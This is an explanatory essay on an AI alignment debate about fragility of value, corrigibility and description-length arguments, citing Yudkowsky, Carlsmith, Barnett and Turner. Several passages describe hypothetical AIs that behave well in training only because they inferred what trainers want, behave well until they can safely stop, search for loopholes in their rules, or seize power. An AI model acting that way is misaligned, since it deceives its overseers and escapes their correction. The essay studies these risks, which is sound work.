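### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgments. He thought the difficult part was getting those judgments into its preferences. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need them, but they were never the main obstacle. In a note he later added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he explained that the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, and that this complexity matters because it affects how much someone has to get an AI to *want*.

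Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim the post had explicitly rejected. The post claimed that MIRI had thought it difficult both to specify human values and to make an AI care about them. Barnett has good evidence for this, including a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy. Both sides accept that an AI can know human values without caring about them. They disagree about how much a good specification helps in making it care, and that matters more than their dispute over what MIRI said.

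A defender of MIRI's view argued that this helps less than one might think, because reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. An AI with mistaken ideas about chemistry makes wrong predictions and learns from them, but an AI with the wrong goals can be just as good at chemistry. On this view, complexity multiplies the difficulty of giving an AI the right goals but isn't its source.

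Critics pointed out that training also penalizes bad preferences, because developers choose what to reward. For example, a model that learns never to lie will lose points on cases where lying saves a life. The defender replied that an AI with an unrelated goal might behave well only because it had worked out what its trainers wanted. It would then score as well as an AI with the intended goal.

Another participant turned this into an argument about description length. Suppose that training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits the data, given what the model already knows about the world. A low conditional complexity for human values is then not enough, because rival goals may be even simpler. Write θ for the model's knowledge, v for human values and w for a rival that behaves equally well in training. If each extra bit halves a goal's probability, the odds in favor of the rival are

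2^(K(v|θ) − K(w|θ))

If human values take 300 bits to describe and the rival takes 250, the rival is 2^50 times as likely. A better model might reduce these figures to 200 and 150, but the odds would stay the same. The participant added that there may be many such rivals, since an AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to behave well until it can safely stop.

This argument is a strong reply to anyone who infers safety from a short description, but it relies on an idealized picture of training, and nobody knows how long the two descriptions are. The participant suggested that merely predicting text might be an especially simple goal to specify, which could make some AI systems safer than the argument implies.

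### Exact values and safe instructions

In a later essay, Carlsmith responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI optimizing the long-term future with slightly wrong values would create a nearly worthless world, but he denies that we need to build such an AI. In his view, a better aim is an AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power, even if its motives are somewhat alien. This is close to what researchers call *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

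Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behavior throughout training. The two AIs will behave differently in some strange situations, but the second only needs to avoid catastrophe in the situations it actually meets. Similarly, a program can reliably sort unfamiliar photographs of cats even if its concept of a cat differs slightly from ours. That difference would matter much more if the program had to produce the most catlike image possible. Carlsmith thinks refusing to seize power is more like sorting than maximizing, so small errors should be less dangerous.

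The main difficulty is that people will also want AI systems to achieve ambitious goals, such as making a lot of money over ten years. An AI with such a goal has a reason to look for gaps in its own rules. Suppose there are 10,000 harmful plans and the AI's concept of honesty rules out 99.9% of them. An AI that considers a few ordinary plans will probably never come across the remaining ten, but an AI that searches everywhere for the most profitable permitted plan may well find one. Making the rules absolute isn't an easy fix, because Carlsmith expects that this would leave an AI too cautious to be useful.

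Carlsmith points out that although there are arguments for the fragility of value, nobody has made a comparable case for the fragility of corrigibility. Such a case would have to show that slightly different motives, which lead to identical behavior in training, probably lead to *catastrophic* behavior afterwards. Carlsmith objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's book mostly shows that an AI's motives won't generalize perfectly. The book does offer a reason to expect worse, which is that a superintelligence's intelligence would give it new options, so it would constantly face situations unlike its training. Carlsmith replies that developers might be able to increase an AI's abilities while it has no dangerous options, and then test it extensively before giving it any.

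The two sides now argue less about AIs whose values almost match ours. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says the book doesn't rely much on the old fragility thesis because current methods are too crude to produce such a close match. He expects goals that look roughly right in training but have a very different optimum outside it, rather than an AI that cares about love, fun and novelty but not about music and freedom. Carlsmith is more hopeful, especially about systems of intermediate ability, but still considers it extremely dangerous to depend on powerful AI with motives that nobody understands.

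### Which versions need the evolutionary premise

"Fragility" now covers several claims, and the premise that a messy evolutionary history leads to a long description supports only some of them:

| Claim | Does it need the premise? |
|---|---|
| A goal that people write by hand will leave out something vital | It needs a long description, but evolution is only one reason to expect one |
| Slightly different values lead to very different futures under strong optimization | No |
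| Training won't reliably make an AI care about what people intend | No, though long descriptions may make it harder |
| Small flaws in an AI's willingness to accept correction will be catastrophic | No |
| A future that nothing steers toward human values will be almost worthless | No, but it needs human values to be an uncommon result |

The first claim depends most on description length. It could be true because of evolution, because of what people learn during their lives, or because every attempt to shorten Frankena's list has failed. The claim also requires the missing part to be vital, which we can't infer from the length of the description.

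A comment on Arbital shows why the third claim doesn't depend on values being complex. Even if everyone were certain that they wanted only as much diamond as possible, they still wouldn't be ready to commit irrevocably to one exact definition of that goal. The reply was that uncertainty about humanity's distant future would be manageable if people could specify simple tasks safely, but that they might struggle even to get an AI to paint every car pink without it filling galaxies with pink cars.

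Turner reads Yudkowsky's original claim as closest to the last one in the table. A good world needs resources, and most other goals are better served by using those resources differently. Unless something with goals like ours steers the future, the resources will probably go elsewhere. Turner adds that no plan can serve every possible goal at once. Someone who knows nothing about which goal is right can't guarantee getting more than half of the value they could have achieved.

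This claim depends more on how often other processes produce values like ours than on how long those values take to describe. Kindness might take only a few hundred bits to describe and still be missing from almost every other kind of mind, or it might take millions of bits and appear wherever social animals raise helpless young. Evidence that some motives evolve repeatedly therefore weakens the claim a little for intelligent aliens. That evidence is less direct for AI, because training on human text differs so much from natural selection.
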